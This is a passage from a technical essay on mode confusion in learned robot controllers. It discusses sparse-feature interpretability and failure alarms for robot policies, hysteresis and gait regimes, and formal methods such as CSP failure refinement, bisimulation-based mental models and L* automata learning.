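In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) chose a list of concepts before examining any activity. Some concepts describe the present state, such as the gripper holding the bowl, and others describe a decision, such as closing the gripper next. They named a feature after a concept if the concept was true at least 90% of the times the feature fired, and the feature fired at least 5% of the times the concept was true. The name also had to meet both thresholds on new runs.

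The 5% requirement is low for divergence analysis, because a feature named for closing the gripper may stay off on as many as 95% of the occasions when the gripper is about to close. An analyst can therefore conclude much less from a feature being off than Rushby could from `capture_armed` being false, which meant that capture was disarmed. Combining several features with the same name could reduce this problem.

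Ahmed and colleagues found many feature names that held on new runs. They argue that Swann and colleagues found few general features because they averaged all of a frame's activity vectors before training the autoencoder. Processing the vectors separately also affected stability. Two OpenVLA autoencoders with different random starts shared 81 to 83% of their named features, although only 73% of the shared ones had the same name in both. This is better than Jin and colleagues' result, but theirs covers only the top five features in a ranking, not all the named ones.

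Ahmed and colleagues also applied their naming rule to individual neurons. In OpenVLA, the rule named no neurons, which counts against extending Cammarata's argument to robots. In π0.5's decoder, neurons covered six to eight concepts per task, and features covered seven to ten. The list of concepts limits both results, because the rule would not name a neuron with one clear function if that function was not on the list.

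To test whether the features influence actions, the researchers held one feature at a time at 1.5 times the highest value it had reached during training. In OpenVLA, for 12 of 14 motion concepts, this raised the share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. Random directions in the model's activations and other features had almost no such effect, so this is much stronger evidence of a specific effect than a drop in success rate.

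In π0.5, the same test gave the opposite of the expected result. One feature reliably predicted that the arm was about to move in a particular direction, but holding the feature on reduced that movement from 36% of steps to 6%. Ahmed and colleagues traced this to the model itself. Directions of activity that predict a movement point partly against the direction that causes it, even when researchers fit the predictive directions using labelled data. An analyst who relied on prediction alone would therefore get this feature's effect backwards.

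The researchers then built an alarm from the named features. It compares how long each feature has been on and how often it switches with the patterns in successful and failed runs. In simulation with π0.5, a failed run had a 99.1% chance of scoring higher than a successful one, compared with 98.8% for an alarm that used all the activity. The two are effectively tied on this measure, but at its chosen threshold the feature-based alarm caught 99% of failures instead of 95%, with half as many false alarms. Removing duration and switching from a similar alarm for OpenVLA made it clearly worse on two groups of tasks, which suggests that some useful conditions last longer than a single step.

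On a real robot arm, the main version of the alarm was not reliably better than chance. The operator usually stopped a failing attempt within about two seconds, which left little failure to detect.

The features can help an analyst distinguish failures that look the same from outside. If the gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the policy had the wrong position for the bowl or triggered the closing too early. If the feature for closing is active while those for being near the bowl are not, this suggests the second explanation. But such explanations are not yet dependable. A language model given the record of features identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases.

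An alarm of this kind also differs from divergence analysis because it compares a run with other runs, not with what the operator believes. A robot can fail exactly as its operator expected or succeed in a way that surprises everyone watching.

### When a cluster or feature would count as a mode

A cluster or feature that passed both the prediction and intervention parts of the test of effect could reasonably be called a mode.

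To test whether clusters help predict behavior, an analyst could fix them using one set of runs and then forecast, for example, what the robot will do over the next second in new runs, first from the observation alone and then from the observation and the cluster. In a feedforward policy, the network calculates its hidden activity from the observation, so the cluster can't improve a perfect forecast based on everything the network receives. On Mountain Car, for instance, position and velocity determine the whole run. The cluster can add information if the policy has memory, if its calculation starts from random noise, as GR00T's does, or if the operator sees less than the network. For mode confusion, the cluster therefore has to improve on a forecast that uses only what the operator can see.

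Ahmed and colleagues turned features up and held them at values beyond any recorded in training, where the network may behave in ways it never would otherwise. A fairer test would copy in activity recorded at a real moment in another cluster, keep the observation the same, and check whether the robot does what it normally does in that cluster.

The duration of the intervention also matters. A pilot arms the MD-88's capture function once and it stays armed, whereas Ahmed and colleagues had to hold their features on at every step. Jin and colleagues tried shorter interventions on π0.5, using starting positions from which the unmodified robot always succeeded. Zeroing a selected feature for 30 steps early in a run reduced success to 58%, even though the feature was not altered afterwards. So a brief change in activity can have lasting effects, but a failed task doesn't necessarily mean the robot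 switched to another recognisable behaviour. A switch would require the new behaviour to continue after the intervention ended. In a policy without memory, the robot's body and surroundings would have to sustain that behaviour.

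## Distinct operating regimes in the closed loop

A legged robot may switch between walking and running, even though its network computes every command with the same smooth function. An operating regime is a range of conditions in which the closed loop shows one recognisable pattern of behaviour, such as walking.

Dynamical systems theory helps explain how regimes arise. An attractor is a state, or a repeating cycle of states, that a system settles into and returns to after a small disturbance. Its basin is the set of starting states that lead to it. If a closed loop has two attractors under the same conditions, its past determines which one it is in. It may then show hysteresis, switching between them at one input value when the input rises and at a different value when the input falls.

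### A smooth controller with two stable states

Suppose an inspection robot drives along a corridor with a drain running down the middle. Let *x* be its distance in metres to the right of the drain. To keep the robot about a metre to one side or the other, the controller commands a sideways speed of *x* − *x*³ metres per second. The operator's joystick adds a further sideways speed *u*, so that

d*x*/d*t* = *x* − *x*³ + *u*

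The controller's command depends only on the robot's current position and changes smoothly with it. Setting d*x*/d*t* to zero gives the positions where the robot stops moving sideways:

| Joystick *u* | Stable position on the left | Boundary between basins | Stable position on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.19 | none | none |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | −0.34 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | none | none | 1.19 |

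With the joystick centred, a robot that starts anywhere to the left of the drain settles a metre to the left of it, and one that starts to the right settles a metre to the right. As *u* rises, the left-hand stable position and the basin boundary move towards each other. They meet at *x* = −1/√3, or about −0.58, when *u* reaches 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. Above that value, only the right-hand position remains. The right-hand position disappears in the same way when *u* falls to about −0.385, so the robot has two stable positions when *u* is between these two values.

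Suppose the operator starts with the joystick at −0.5 and moves it slowly to the right. The robot creeps towards the drain until *u* passes 0.385, then crosses over and settles 1.15 metres to the right of it. If the operator then moves the joystick slowly back, the robot stays on the right until *u* falls below −0.385.

An operator who sees only the joystick cannot tell which side the robot is on while *u* is between the two limits. Someone who has always found the robot on the left when the joystick is centred may push the joystick past 0.385, let go and expect the robot to return to the left. The crossing can also happen long after the action that caused it. If the robot is at rest at *u* = 0.3 and the operator increases *u* to 0.4, the robot takes about 16 seconds to reach the drain, because it moves very slowly past the point where the stable position used to be.

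A disturbance can switch the regime without any action by the operator. A bump has to move the robot a metre to do this when the joystick is centred, but only 45 centimetres when *u* = 0.3.

Henzinger's thermostat also switches at different temperatures when warming and cooling, but its designer wrote both thresholds into it. The value 0.385 isn't written into the robot's controller, but results from the controller and the robot's motion together.

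### Agents that search for an odour

The corridor robot has two regimes by construction. To see whether training produces them, Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes*, used reinforcement learning to train recurrent policies to find the source of an odour, a problem that flying insects face. The simulated source releases puffs of odour into a wind that may change direction. The agent senses only the local odour concentration and the two components of the wind relative to its own heading, and it outputs a turn and a forward speed 25 times a second. Because the odour arrives in puffs, an agent that detects none may have lost the plume or may only be between puffs.

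Singh and colleagues trained 14 networks from different random starting parameters and analysed the five that found the source most often. They divided the agents' behaviour into three kinds:

- *tracking*, in which the agent moves quickly towards the source or weaves along the edge of the plume, meeting odour at intervals of less than half a second;
- *recovering*, in which it makes large, irregular movements, usually across the wind, about half a second after losing the odour;
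- *lost*, in which it spirals or swings from side to side, typically after more than a second without odour.

The researchers defined these behaviours themselves rather than discovering them with an algorithm. They labelled each moment by the time since the agent last met the odour, and chose the thresholds by looking at the agents' paths. The *lost* label starts after 1.0 seconds for two of the agents and after as much as 1.52 seconds for another. The order of the behaviours after an agent loses the odour is therefore partly a matter of definition. Averages for the three groups would also differ even if the agent's behaviour changed gradually with the time since it last met the odour.

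The activity of the networks' 64 memory units is better evidence of distinct regimes. Singh and colleagues compressed this activity to two or three dimensions and coloured it by behaviour. It followed a funnel-shaped path while the agent was tracking and a roughly repeating loop while the agent was lost. These two regimes overlapped, and activity during recovery occupied a shapeless area between them, so the three labelled behaviours corresponded to two regimes and a transition. Roughly the same structure appeared in four of the five agents.

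The labels only determine the loop's colour, so they could not have created it. But a spiralling agent feels the wind from a regularly changing direction, so its own movement may help drive the loop. An experimenter could test this by holding the inputs constant and checking whether the loop continues.

An earlier version of the study, *Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes* (Singh, van Breugel and colleagues, 2021), also measured how long the transitions took. The researchers found a centre for the tracking regime by averaging the activity over the last second of successful runs, and a centre for the lost regime by doing the same for runs in which the agent strayed out of bounds. They counted an agent as having entered a regime once its activity came within half the distance between the two centres of that regime's centre. Four of the five agents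 took significantly longer to enter the lost regime after leaving the plume than to enter the tracking regime after meeting it. The exception also had no clear loop in its activity.

Unequal durations do not prove hysteresis, because a network with only one attractor could produce the same asymmetry by measuring the time since the last puff. One puff shows that the plume is near, but an agent has to wait before a lack of odour means much. The asymmetry still matters to an operator watching the odour sensor, because a reading of zero can occur during any of the three behaviours.

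Singh and colleagues also sorted the agents' moves into six types and measured how much the past helps to predict an agent's next move. A classifier given only the current observation was right 49% to 74% of the time, depending on the agent. Adding the agent's heading, the time since it last met the plume and two running averages of recent odour raised its accuracy to 67% to 84%. Time since the last encounter was always one of the two most useful inputs.

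### Gaits and built-in oscillators

The gaits of legged robots are more familiar regimes. In a trot, diagonally opposite legs move together, and in a pronk all four do. Shafiee, Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2024), in *Viability leads to the emergence of gait transitions*, trained a feedforward network to take a four-legged robot across a series of gaps. In simulation, the robot trotted up to the gaps and pronked across them, although nobody had programmed it to switch gaits.

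The approaching gap triggers the switch. The network receives the distance from each foot to the near and far edges of the next gap. *DeepTransition* (Shafiee, Bellegarda and Ijspeert, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that a policy that received only the distance from the robot's body succeeded 23% of the time.

Shafiee and colleagues then ran a policy on a real Unitree A1 robot. It crossed four gaps, the widest 30 centimetres, at 1.3 metres per second, changing from trot to pronk as it reached them and back to trot after the last. They supplied the distances to the gaps from a matching run in simulation rather than having the robot detect the gaps itself. If a real gap had been out of place, the robot would presumably have changed gait at the wrong point.

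Part of the gait is built in. Each leg has an oscillator, a small equation that produces a repeating stride. If θᵢ is the point that leg *i* has reached in its stride, then

dθᵢ/d*t* = ωᵢ + Σⱼ *r*ⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ − φᵢⱼ)

The network sets the frequency ωᵢ and influences the amplitude *r*ⱼ. The sum pulls each pair of legs towards a fixed offset φᵢⱼ, with a strength that depends on *w*ᵢⱼ. For the gaps, Shafiee and colleagues set every *w*ᵢⱼ to zero. The stepping rhythm was still built in, but the coordination that distinguishes a trot from a pronk therefore came from the network and the robot's body.

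On flat ground, by contrast, they set the weights to 1, chose the offsets for a walk or a trot, and trained a separate network for each gait. Their comparison helps in studying which gait suits which speed, but it doesn't show one controller switching between the two gaits.

The robot succeeded 48% of the time when forced to walk across the gaps, 13% when forced to trot and 25% when forced to bound. The paper takes this as evidence that switching to a pronk helps the robot avoid falling. The comparison did not include a robot forced to pronk all the way, so it shows that those three gaits are unsuitable but not that the robot needs to change gait.

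Later work mostly leaves the choice of gait to the user. In *AllGaits* (Bellegarda, Shafiee and Ijspeert, 2024), one policy produces nine gaits on a real robot. The user selects a table of offsets, and strong coupling between the oscillators enforces them. The network doesn't receive the selected gait as an input, but the nine gaits are distinct because the designers wrote nine tables. *Towards Dynamic Quadrupedal Gaits* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the oscillators with clock signals and gives the offsets directly to the network. The user chooses a gait by joystick. In both systems, the gaits are named modes that an analyst can read from the design, but they are not evidence that training creates modes.

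The two-legged simulated robot in *Multimodal bipedal locomotion generation with passive dynamics via deep reinforcement learning* (Koseki, Kutsuzawa and colleagues, 2023) is a better case for that. Its controller is a feedforward network with two hidden layers of 100 units and no oscillator. The hips have springs but no motors, so the network can swing the legs only indirectly, by pushing them up and down. Changing a single command takes the robot from a walk to a run. In training, that command set how strongly the reward favoured speed.

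The robot settled into different repeating cycles for walking and running. It walked nearly upright with at least one foot always on the ground, and ran leaning forward, leaving the ground in every stride. These regimes come from the closed loop, since the network has no memory and nobody specified a rhythm.

The separation between walking and running is incomplete, however. The robot walked at 0.51 to 0.63 metres per second and ran at 1.81 to 3.02. Between those speeds its steps were irregular, with both feet sometimes on the ground together and sometimes both in the air. This transition covers almost half of the robot's speed range. Other machines change gait even more gradually. *Phase-Based Multi-Gait Learning for a Salamander-Like Robot* (2025) describes smooth, continuous transitions between commanded gaits on a real robot, although training never included a change of gait. An analyst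 who assumed sharp switches in that robot would draw boundaries that do not exist.

### Measuring hysteresis

Animals do show hysteresis. *Adaptive Control Strategies for Interlimb Coordination in Legged Robots*, a review, describes treadmill experiments in which humans and some four-legged animals change gait at one speed as the belt speeds up and at another as it slows down. Between those speeds, either gait can occur. The review includes data from a dog switching between a walk and a trot. According to *Simple analytical model reveals the functional role of embodied sensorimotor interaction*, dogs can change gait abruptly, while sheep and stick insects change gradually. The paper attributes abrupt changes with hysteresis to the mechanism in the corridor example, where a stable state and an unstable one meet and disappear.

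The evidence from learned controllers is weaker. Koseki and colleagues changed their robot's command steadily over 0.6 seconds. The robot went from walking to running in less than two steps but took about four to return to walking. They attribute the difference to hysteresis and also suggest that straightening up from a forward lean takes more energy than starting to lean.

A fast change of command cannot separate hysteresis from ordinary lag. In a system with one attractor, d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + *u*, *x* trails 0.1 below *u* when *u* rises steadily by 0.1 per second, and stays 0.1 above it when *u* falls at the same rate. The difference between the rising and falling curves shrinks to a tenth when the sweep is ten times slower. In the corridor example, the distance between the two switching points approaches 0.77 rather than zero as the sweep slows.

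Koseki and colleagues also tested commands at intervals of 0.01, but started the robot from the same initial state each time. This gives one gait per command and would miss a second gait that the robot could reach only from a different initial state. A clearer test would use one command in the transitional range, start the robot once from a steady walk and once from a steady run, and check whether both gaits persist.

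Some experiments already come close to this design. In *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion* (2025), the commanded speed of a humanoid robot rises and falls between 0 and 3 metres per second while the robot stands, walks and runs. Comparing the speeds at which each gait begins and ends would reveal any hysteresis, provided the speed changed slowly enough and no external rule selected the gait. In *A Trainable CPG Framework for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), a robot performs five commanded gaits, then repeats them in reverse order. Its body height in each gait is about the same both times, which suggests that the order has little effect on how the robot performs the gaits. The experiment cannot show hysteresis in the choice of gait, because the user chooses the gait.

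### Regimes as modes

Regimes pass the separation test when the closed loop has several attractors and spends little time between them. The corridor robot passes because it stays near the drain only while crossing. Koseki's robot passes at low and high speeds but not at intermediate ones. An analyst can check this by recording how much time the machine spends outside every regime as it runs.

An attractor persists by definition, because the system returns to it after a small disturbance. A gait lasts for many strides, whereas sensor noise alone can move a network back and forth between linear regions. The largest disturbance the system can recover from depends on its distance to the edge of the regime's basin of attraction, which can shrink long before an operator notices any change in behaviour.

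Regimes also allow a cleaner test of effect than features inside a network do, because an experimenter can push the machine from one basin into another without changing any commands. If someone moves the corridor robot from one metre left of the drain to 10 centimetres right of it, the robot continues to the right-hand position on its own. As with arming the MD-88's capture function, a brief intervention has a lasting effect. Singh and colleagues' classifier supports the prediction part of the test for their agents, but they did not push the memory from one regime into the other.

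Regimes have an advantage in relevance because they describe what the machine is doing in terms an operator can observe. Someone supervising a robot that searches for a gas leak would want to know whether it is following the plume or has lost it. Not every difference between regimes matters, though. If a trot and a pace carry a robot equally safely, the operator may be able to treat them as one.

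The main weakness of regimes is their stability. They have one advantage over linear regions here, because two networks that give the same commands have the same regimes, however different their internal structure. But an analyst has to find the boundaries between regimes by experiment, and those boundaries can move. Suppose a heavy load halves the first term of the corridor robot's equation, giving d*x*/d*t* = 0.5*x* − *x*³ + *u*. The switching points move from ±0.385 to about ±0.136, so a joystick setting of 0.2, which previously only nudged the robot, now sends it across the drain. If the coefficient of the first term falls to zero or below, the two regimes merge into one.

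Terrain can have a similar effect. In *Longitudinal quasi-static stability predicts changes in dog gait on rough terrain*, dogs' walking became more like a trot on rough ground. Retraining can remove regimes. Shafiee and colleagues trained 27 policies that differed only in how the reward weighted progress without falling, energy use and the force of footfalls. Fourteen never learned to move, and another walked up to the first gap and stopped.

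Mapping the boundaries also takes many runs. *A Quadruped Robot Exhibiting Spontaneous Gait Transitions* describes one method, which is to start the robot many times with its legs in different phases, watch for 20 seconds to see where each run settles, and fit a curve whose valleys represent the stable gaits. The curve could be fitted to a single number that summarized the pattern of the four legs, but Koseki's robot has 13 state variables besides the command, and trying every combination of ten values of each would take 10¹³ runs. An analyst therefore has to sample, and may miss a regime with a small basin.

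## Defining a mode by what the machine may do next

An experimenter can map operating regimes without looking inside the network, because regimes appear in how the machine moves. Bredereke and Lankenau (2002), in *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, also describe modes from the outside. They argue that an analyst who wants to solve the user's problems has to take the user's point of view, and the user cannot see the machine's internal state. They therefore define a mode as a potential future behaviour, so two conditions of a machine are different modes only if the machine may later do something different.

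If a mode is a set of possible futures, a network can be in a mode that nobody wrote down. This definition gives a reply to the argument that divergence analysis cannot apply to learned controllers, which is based on the assumption that the analyst must read a list of modes and transitions from the machine's design.

### Traces, refusals and refinement

Bredereke and Lankenau write their definition in CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a notation that describes a machine by the events it takes part in. An event is something relevant that happens in the machine's surroundings, such as a user pushing a joystick or a wheelchair starting to move. A trace is a sequence of events the machine can go through.

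Traces alone can't describe every surprise, because a machine can also surprise its user by not doing something. CSP therefore also records refusals, which are the events that the machine may block after a given trace. For example, after a robotic wheelchair comes within 70 centimetres of a wall, it may block further forward movement. In CSP, a trace paired with a set of blocked events is called a "failure", even if nothing has gone wrong. A potential future behaviour is a set of these failures.

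To avoid surprising the user, the machine as the user perceives it has to meet two conditions:

- it does only what the mental model allows;
- it never blocks an event that the mental model says must be possible.

If both hold, the machine is a failure refinement of the mental model, much as a correct program implements its specification. Bredereke and Lankenau say that a mode confusion occurs exactly when this relation does not hold.

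The MD-88 incident fits this description. In the pilot's mental model, the aircraft must level off at the selected altitude, but the real aircraft blocks that event and keeps climbing. An analyst can describe this mismatch without mentioning the capture function or the altitude capture mode.

The relation works in only one direction. If users know that a wheelchair may pass an obstacle on either side but not which side it will take, neither side surprises them. Rushby's agreement condition is stricter because it requires equality. In their later paper, Bredereke and Lankenau argue that the analyst doesn't need such equivalence.

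Even a mental model in which anything may happen meets the weaker requirement, so an analyst who wants a useful result must start from one that makes definite predictions. Bredereke and Lankenau treat such vagueness as a separate problem, because a user who must track many possible futures can run out of mental capacity.

### The Bremen wheelchair

Bredereke and Lankenau applied their definition to Rolland, a robotic wheelchair built in Bremen. The user drives it with a joystick, and its software brakes or steers around obstacles. They took the mental model from an experienced driver, Lankenau himself. Its four parts were standing still, driving under the user's control, avoiding an obstacle, and steering back to the original direction. They then used FDR, a program that checks failure refinement, to compare the model with a description of the wheelchair.

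One trace that FDR found begins with the wheelchair standing still. The user moves the joystick to the right and the wheels turn, although in the mental model they stay straight at zero speed. The wheelchair makes a wider curve if the user starts steering only once it is moving, so a user who doesn't know that the wheels can turn at a standstill may fail to clear an obstacle.

In another trace, the wheelchair is driving around a right-hand curve at full speed when it suddenly stops, although the only obstacle the user can see is still at a safe distance. The sensors have detected a closer obstacle outside the user's view. The user believes the wheelchair is under joystick control, but it is avoiding an obstacle.

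Bredereke and Lankenau resolved both problems by correcting the mental model rather than the wheelchair. FDR then explored about 100,000 states and proved that no other mode confusions remained. The proof covers only one expert's beliefs and holds only while they stay the same.

FDR could complete this search only on a simplified description, because the detailed one had far too many states. A wheelchair approaching an obstacle at 81.5 centimetres per second poses the same problem as one approaching at 82, so the 2002 paper treats every speed above 80 as "fast". The later model uses only three values, standstill, slow and fast, for speed commands that range from 42 centimetres per second backwards to 84 forwards. It leaves out direction because driving backwards raised the same problems as driving forwards.

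The same simplification separates modes from states. Suppose the wheels are about to turn by 30 degrees in one case and 35 in another. These are two states because their futures differ, but the difference doesn't matter for avoiding obstacles. Bredereke and Lankenau count them as one mode, because two modes must differ in a way that matters for safety. A user who expected 30 degrees and got 35 would have an automation surprise but not a mode confusion.

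### What the operator needs to know

Combéfis and Pecheur (2009), in *A Bisimulation-Based Approach to the Analysis of Human-Computer Interaction*, ask what an operator must know to use a machine properly. They divide visible events into commands, which the operator triggers, and observations, which the machine triggers and the operator notices. A mental model allows full control if, at every moment of use, it includes exactly the commands the machine accepts and at least every observation the machine may produce.

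Full control is more lenient than failure refinement when an expected observation never comes. In *A Formal Framework for the Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions*, Combéfis (2013) considers this case less serious because it affects only an operator who is actively waiting for the observation. But the captain in the MD-88 simulator was doing that, waiting for the aircraft to level off. A full-control check would find the problem only if the analyst had included an observation that the pilot's model does not expect, such as "passes the selected altitude". Failure refinement would also find it from the missing level-off.

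Combéfis and Pecheur merge states that the operator need not tell apart to compute the smallest mental model that allows full control. To decide which states can be merged, they adapt bisimulation, a standard way of comparing states. Two states are bisimilar if any event possible in one is also possible in the other and leads to states that are also bisimilar. Combéfis and Pecheur keep this rule for commands but relax it for observations. Merged states may produce different observations, as long as any observation they share leads to states that can also be merged.

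They illustrate the method on the semi-automatic gearbox of a large vehicle, which has three low gears, two medium and three high. The driver pushes a lever up or pulls it down to change level. Within a level the gearbox shifts by itself, and the driver can hear it do so. The computation runs as follows:

1. Group the eight gears by the commands they accept. The low gears accept only a push, the high gears only a pull, and the medium gears accept both.
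2. Check where each command leads. A push leads to the medium level from the first and second low gears but to the high level from the third, so the third becomes a separate group.
3. Check the automatic shifts. A shift up from the second low gear now leads to a different group from a shift up from the first, so those two separate as well.
4. Repeat until nothing more separates. Five groups remain: each of the low gears, the medium level and the high level.

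The designers had three modes in mind, but the driver needs five. A driver who thinks only in terms of low, medium and high will sometimes push the lever expecting medium and get high. The analyst found this likely mode confusion by computation from a description of the machine alone, without interviewing anyone.

In some designs, no mental model allows full control. Combéfis describes a television decoder that tries to connect to the internet when the user switches it on. The channel button works only if the connection succeeds, and the user cannot see whether it has. Different commands can therefore be available after the same visible history. The algorithm returns pressing "on" as the sequence that causes the problem, and a visible "online" signal would solve it. This resembles the Boeing 737 example, in which no mental model based on the cockpit displays could predict where the aircraft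 would level off.

The smallest full-control model can still be too large for a person to learn. Combéfis reduced a model of an air conditioner from 194,400 states to 1,080 in 49 seconds, but nobody could keep track of 1,080 states while operating one. *State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions* (Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur, 2014) reports that its techniques could not handle the full model of an autopilot built at NASA.

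### Learning the model by experiment

The gearbox computation starts from a complete list of states and transitions, which nobody has for a learned controller. An analyst can instead build such a list from experiments. The standard method is L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. It alternates between two kinds of query:

- a membership query, which in its original form checks whether a given sequence belongs to the unknown behaviour. For a machine with outputs, it checks what the machine does after a given sequence of inputs;
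- a conjecture, which checks whether a proposed state machine is correct. If it isn't, the answer includes a counterexample, a sequence on which the proposal is wrong.

In the corridor robot example from the discussion of regimes, the robot's sideways speed is *x* − *x*³ + *u*, where *x* is its distance to the right of the drain and *u* is the joystick setting. Suppose the operator uses only two commands. "Push" holds the joystick at 0.5 for two seconds, and "wait" leaves it centred for ten seconds. After each command, the operator notes which side of the drain the robot is on. Every experiment begins with the robot at rest on the left, at *x* = −1.

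The algorithm first tries single commands and pairs of commands, and the robot is on the left after all of them. Because no history tried so far changes what follows, the algorithm proposes a one-state machine in which the robot always stays on the left.

A test with three pushes in a row contradicts this. The robot needs about 4.97 seconds of pushing to reach the drain. Two pushes bring it to *x* = −0.32, from which it would return to the left if the operator waited. A third push takes it across. The algorithm now adds longer follow-ups to its table:

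| Commands so far | then wait | then 1 push | then 2 pushes | then 3 pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | left | left | left | right |
| 1 push | left | left | right | right |
| 2 pushes | left | right | right | right |
| 3 pushes | right | right | right | right |

Each row is a potential future behaviour, and all four rows differ, so the algorithm proposes four states. Waiting returns the robot to the first state from any of the first three, and neither command takes it out of the fourth.

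An operator who has only ever pushed the robot once and then waited will believe that it always returns to the left, and will be wrong on the third consecutive push. *Differentiable Exact Learning* and Koul and colleagues needed access to the network's memory to extract a state machine, but these experiments need only a robot or simulator and a way to reset it, without knowledge of the robot's equation.

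*Model Learning*, a review article, notes that such black-box methods work even when nobody has access to the code. It gives the example of a card reader for internet banking. Chalupar and colleagues built a Lego robot to press the reader's keys and learned a four-state machine, which revealed a security flaw. The new version of the reader had three states and no longer had the flaw. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Weiss and colleagues extended L* to recurrent networks, using the network to answer the membership queries.

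Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2011), in *Learning system abstractions for human operators*, used L* to build full-control models. Neither L* nor the bisimulation method was clearly better in their comparison, but L* could handle more types of systems and produced a counterexample when no full-control model existed. However, their program answers L*'s queries from a finite model of the machine, so it still needs one.

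We can answer the first kind of query directly by experimenting on a black box, but no finite number of experiments can confirm that a conjecture is correct. About half of all random sequences of ten commands contain three pushes in a row, so the corridor robot's crossing is easy to find. If each push lasted 0.4 seconds, crossing would take 13 pushes in a row, and only about 0.5% of random sequences of 100 commands would contain such a run. An algorithm that missed the crossing would stop with a one-state model and report that the robot never leaves the left side.

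Researchers can also apply automata learning to the operator. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) uses it to derive coarse finite-state abstractions of the human in a shared-control system. Divergence analysis needs a model of what the operator expects, which differs from a model of what the operator does.

### Where the finite list comes from

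With the outside view, the analyst doesn't have to read transitions from the network. The modes don't need names either, since the operator can form beliefs about what the machine will do without a word for its condition. But the outside view does not make the list of modes finite.

Before any simplification, the corridor robot has a different potential future at every position. A robot released at *x* = −0.9 and one released at *x* = −0.8 both settle at −1, but they pass through different positions on the way. If every position reading is an event, each starting point is a separate mode. The four-state machine exists because the operator records only the side of the drain and every push lasts two seconds. Pushes of 0.4 seconds would produce 14 states, and the number would grow without limit as the pushes got shorter.

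Likewise, for the controller that steers against a running average of the wind, each value of the average is a separate mode until the analyst decides which differences to ignore. How large those differences can be depends on the operator's task and the precision of the search.

Full control has an additional problem with machines of this kind. The corridor robot accepts both commands in every position, so the first step of the gearbox method would put all its states in one group, and no later step would split them. The resulting mental model has a single state, and after any command the robot may end up on either side. That model is never wrong, but it doesn't help the operator predict anything. A learned controller that accepts every joystick position at all times would give the same result.

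Combéfis and Pecheur encountered a version of this in a smaller model of an air conditioner. The button for raising the temperature is unavailable at the highest setting, so the operator has to keep track of the temperature. They point out that an analyst could instead make the button available at every setting and give it no effect at the highest. The smallest mental model would then no longer include the temperature, so a modelling choice would have changed what the operator supposedly needs to know about the same appliance.

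As a remedy, Combéfis and Pecheur also propose labeling each state with a mode and requiring the mental model to always have the right label. Suppose the analyst labels the corridor robot's states "left" and "right" and requires the operator to know the side without looking. The method first separates the state from which one push crosses the drain, then the state from which two pushes do, and returns the four states in the table. All of those distinctions follow from the analyst's two labels.

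Bredereke and Lankenau make two assumptions that are safer for a wheelchair than for a learned controller. First, they assume general agreement about what the events are, which they say exists between pilots and cockpit designers. A neural network that flies a drone has no such list of events, although its operator's controls and displays provide part of one. Second, they treat their simplification of the machine as correct by definition. This was reasonable for the wheelchair, because they derived its description from the source code and could see what each speed range did. The code of a learned controller is mostly parameters, which do not show where a threshold such as 80 centimetres per second belongs.

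An analysis that uses the wrong threshold can miss a surprise, as in the earlier example of the vehicle on a sloping road. A safer approach is to start from outcomes the operator cares about, such as returning to the lane, and use experiments to find which conditions lead to each.

### Whose modes are they?

One objection is that modes defined this way reflect the analyst's choices rather than the machine itself. If the analyst lowers the threshold for "fast" from 80 to 60 centimetres per second, the list of modes may change even though the wheelchair has not.

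Modes in safety analysis have always depended on a choice of abstraction. Bredereke and Lankenau cite Gavin Doherty, who argued that any treatment of modes has to start from an abstraction that is relevant to the user. Without one, some sequence of inputs would distinguish almost any two states, and nearly every state would be a separate mode. The MD-88's vertical speed mode depends on such a choice. An aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet per minute will behave differently from one climbing at 4,000, but designers, pilots and Rushby count both as the same mode because the difference doesn't affect how the autopilot responds to commands.

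Once the analyst has chosen the events and the differences that matter, the machine determines which histories lead to the same future, so the results are not arbitrary. The gearbox, for example, needed five modes although its designers had intended three. Two analysts who make the same choices will also find the same modes under Bredereke and Lankenau's definition, because two sets of failures are either identical or not.

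Full control gives a less definite answer. The 2009 paper treats the relation between states as an equivalence, but Combéfis later showed that it isn't one. A state that never produces a certain observation may be compatible with two others that respond to that observation differently. The analyst can merge it with either one but not both, so a machine may have several smallest mental models. For some machines, merging states cannot produce a smallest model.

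A learned controller differs from an autopilot mainly in who chooses the first abstraction. An autopilot's designers choose it and pilots learn it from the manual, so analyst and operator start from the same list. With a learned controller, the analyst has to propose the relevant distinctions and then check that operators care about them. Relevance is therefore the easiest of the five tests to meet, because the analyst builds it in at the start. Stability depends on whether analysts agree about what matters. Persistence is not guaranteed, because a potential future can last for a single control step. The test of effect excludes almost nothing, because a change of mode is by definition a change in what the machine may do. An analyst can use such a mode to predict behaviour but not to explain what causes it.

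A label chosen by the analyst can still reveal a fact about the machine, as Combéfis's analysis of the Therac-25 shows. The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that gave some patients lethal doses between 1985 and 1987. Combéfis modelled the machine and labelled each state with its beam level, which was X-ray, electron or not set. The machine took eight seconds to change the beam after a correction, and the operators did not keep track of this delay. When Combéfis made the end of the delay invisible in the model, the algorithm returned a sequence in which the operator selects X-rays, corrects this to electrons, and then corrects it back. After this sequence, the machine could be at either beam level, depending on how quickly the operator had typed.

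## Searching for divergence when the controller is continuous

The corridor robot could be treated as a four-state machine because its operator recorded only which side of the drain it was on. With a car or a drone, an analyst may not know in advance which distinctions to record. The analyst can work without a list of modes by keeping the continuous measurements, predicting them from the operator's mental model, and measuring how far the machine departs from the prediction. This requires a way to measure the distance between two motions and a tolerance, which is the largest distance the analyst still counts as agreement.

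### Agreement within a tolerance

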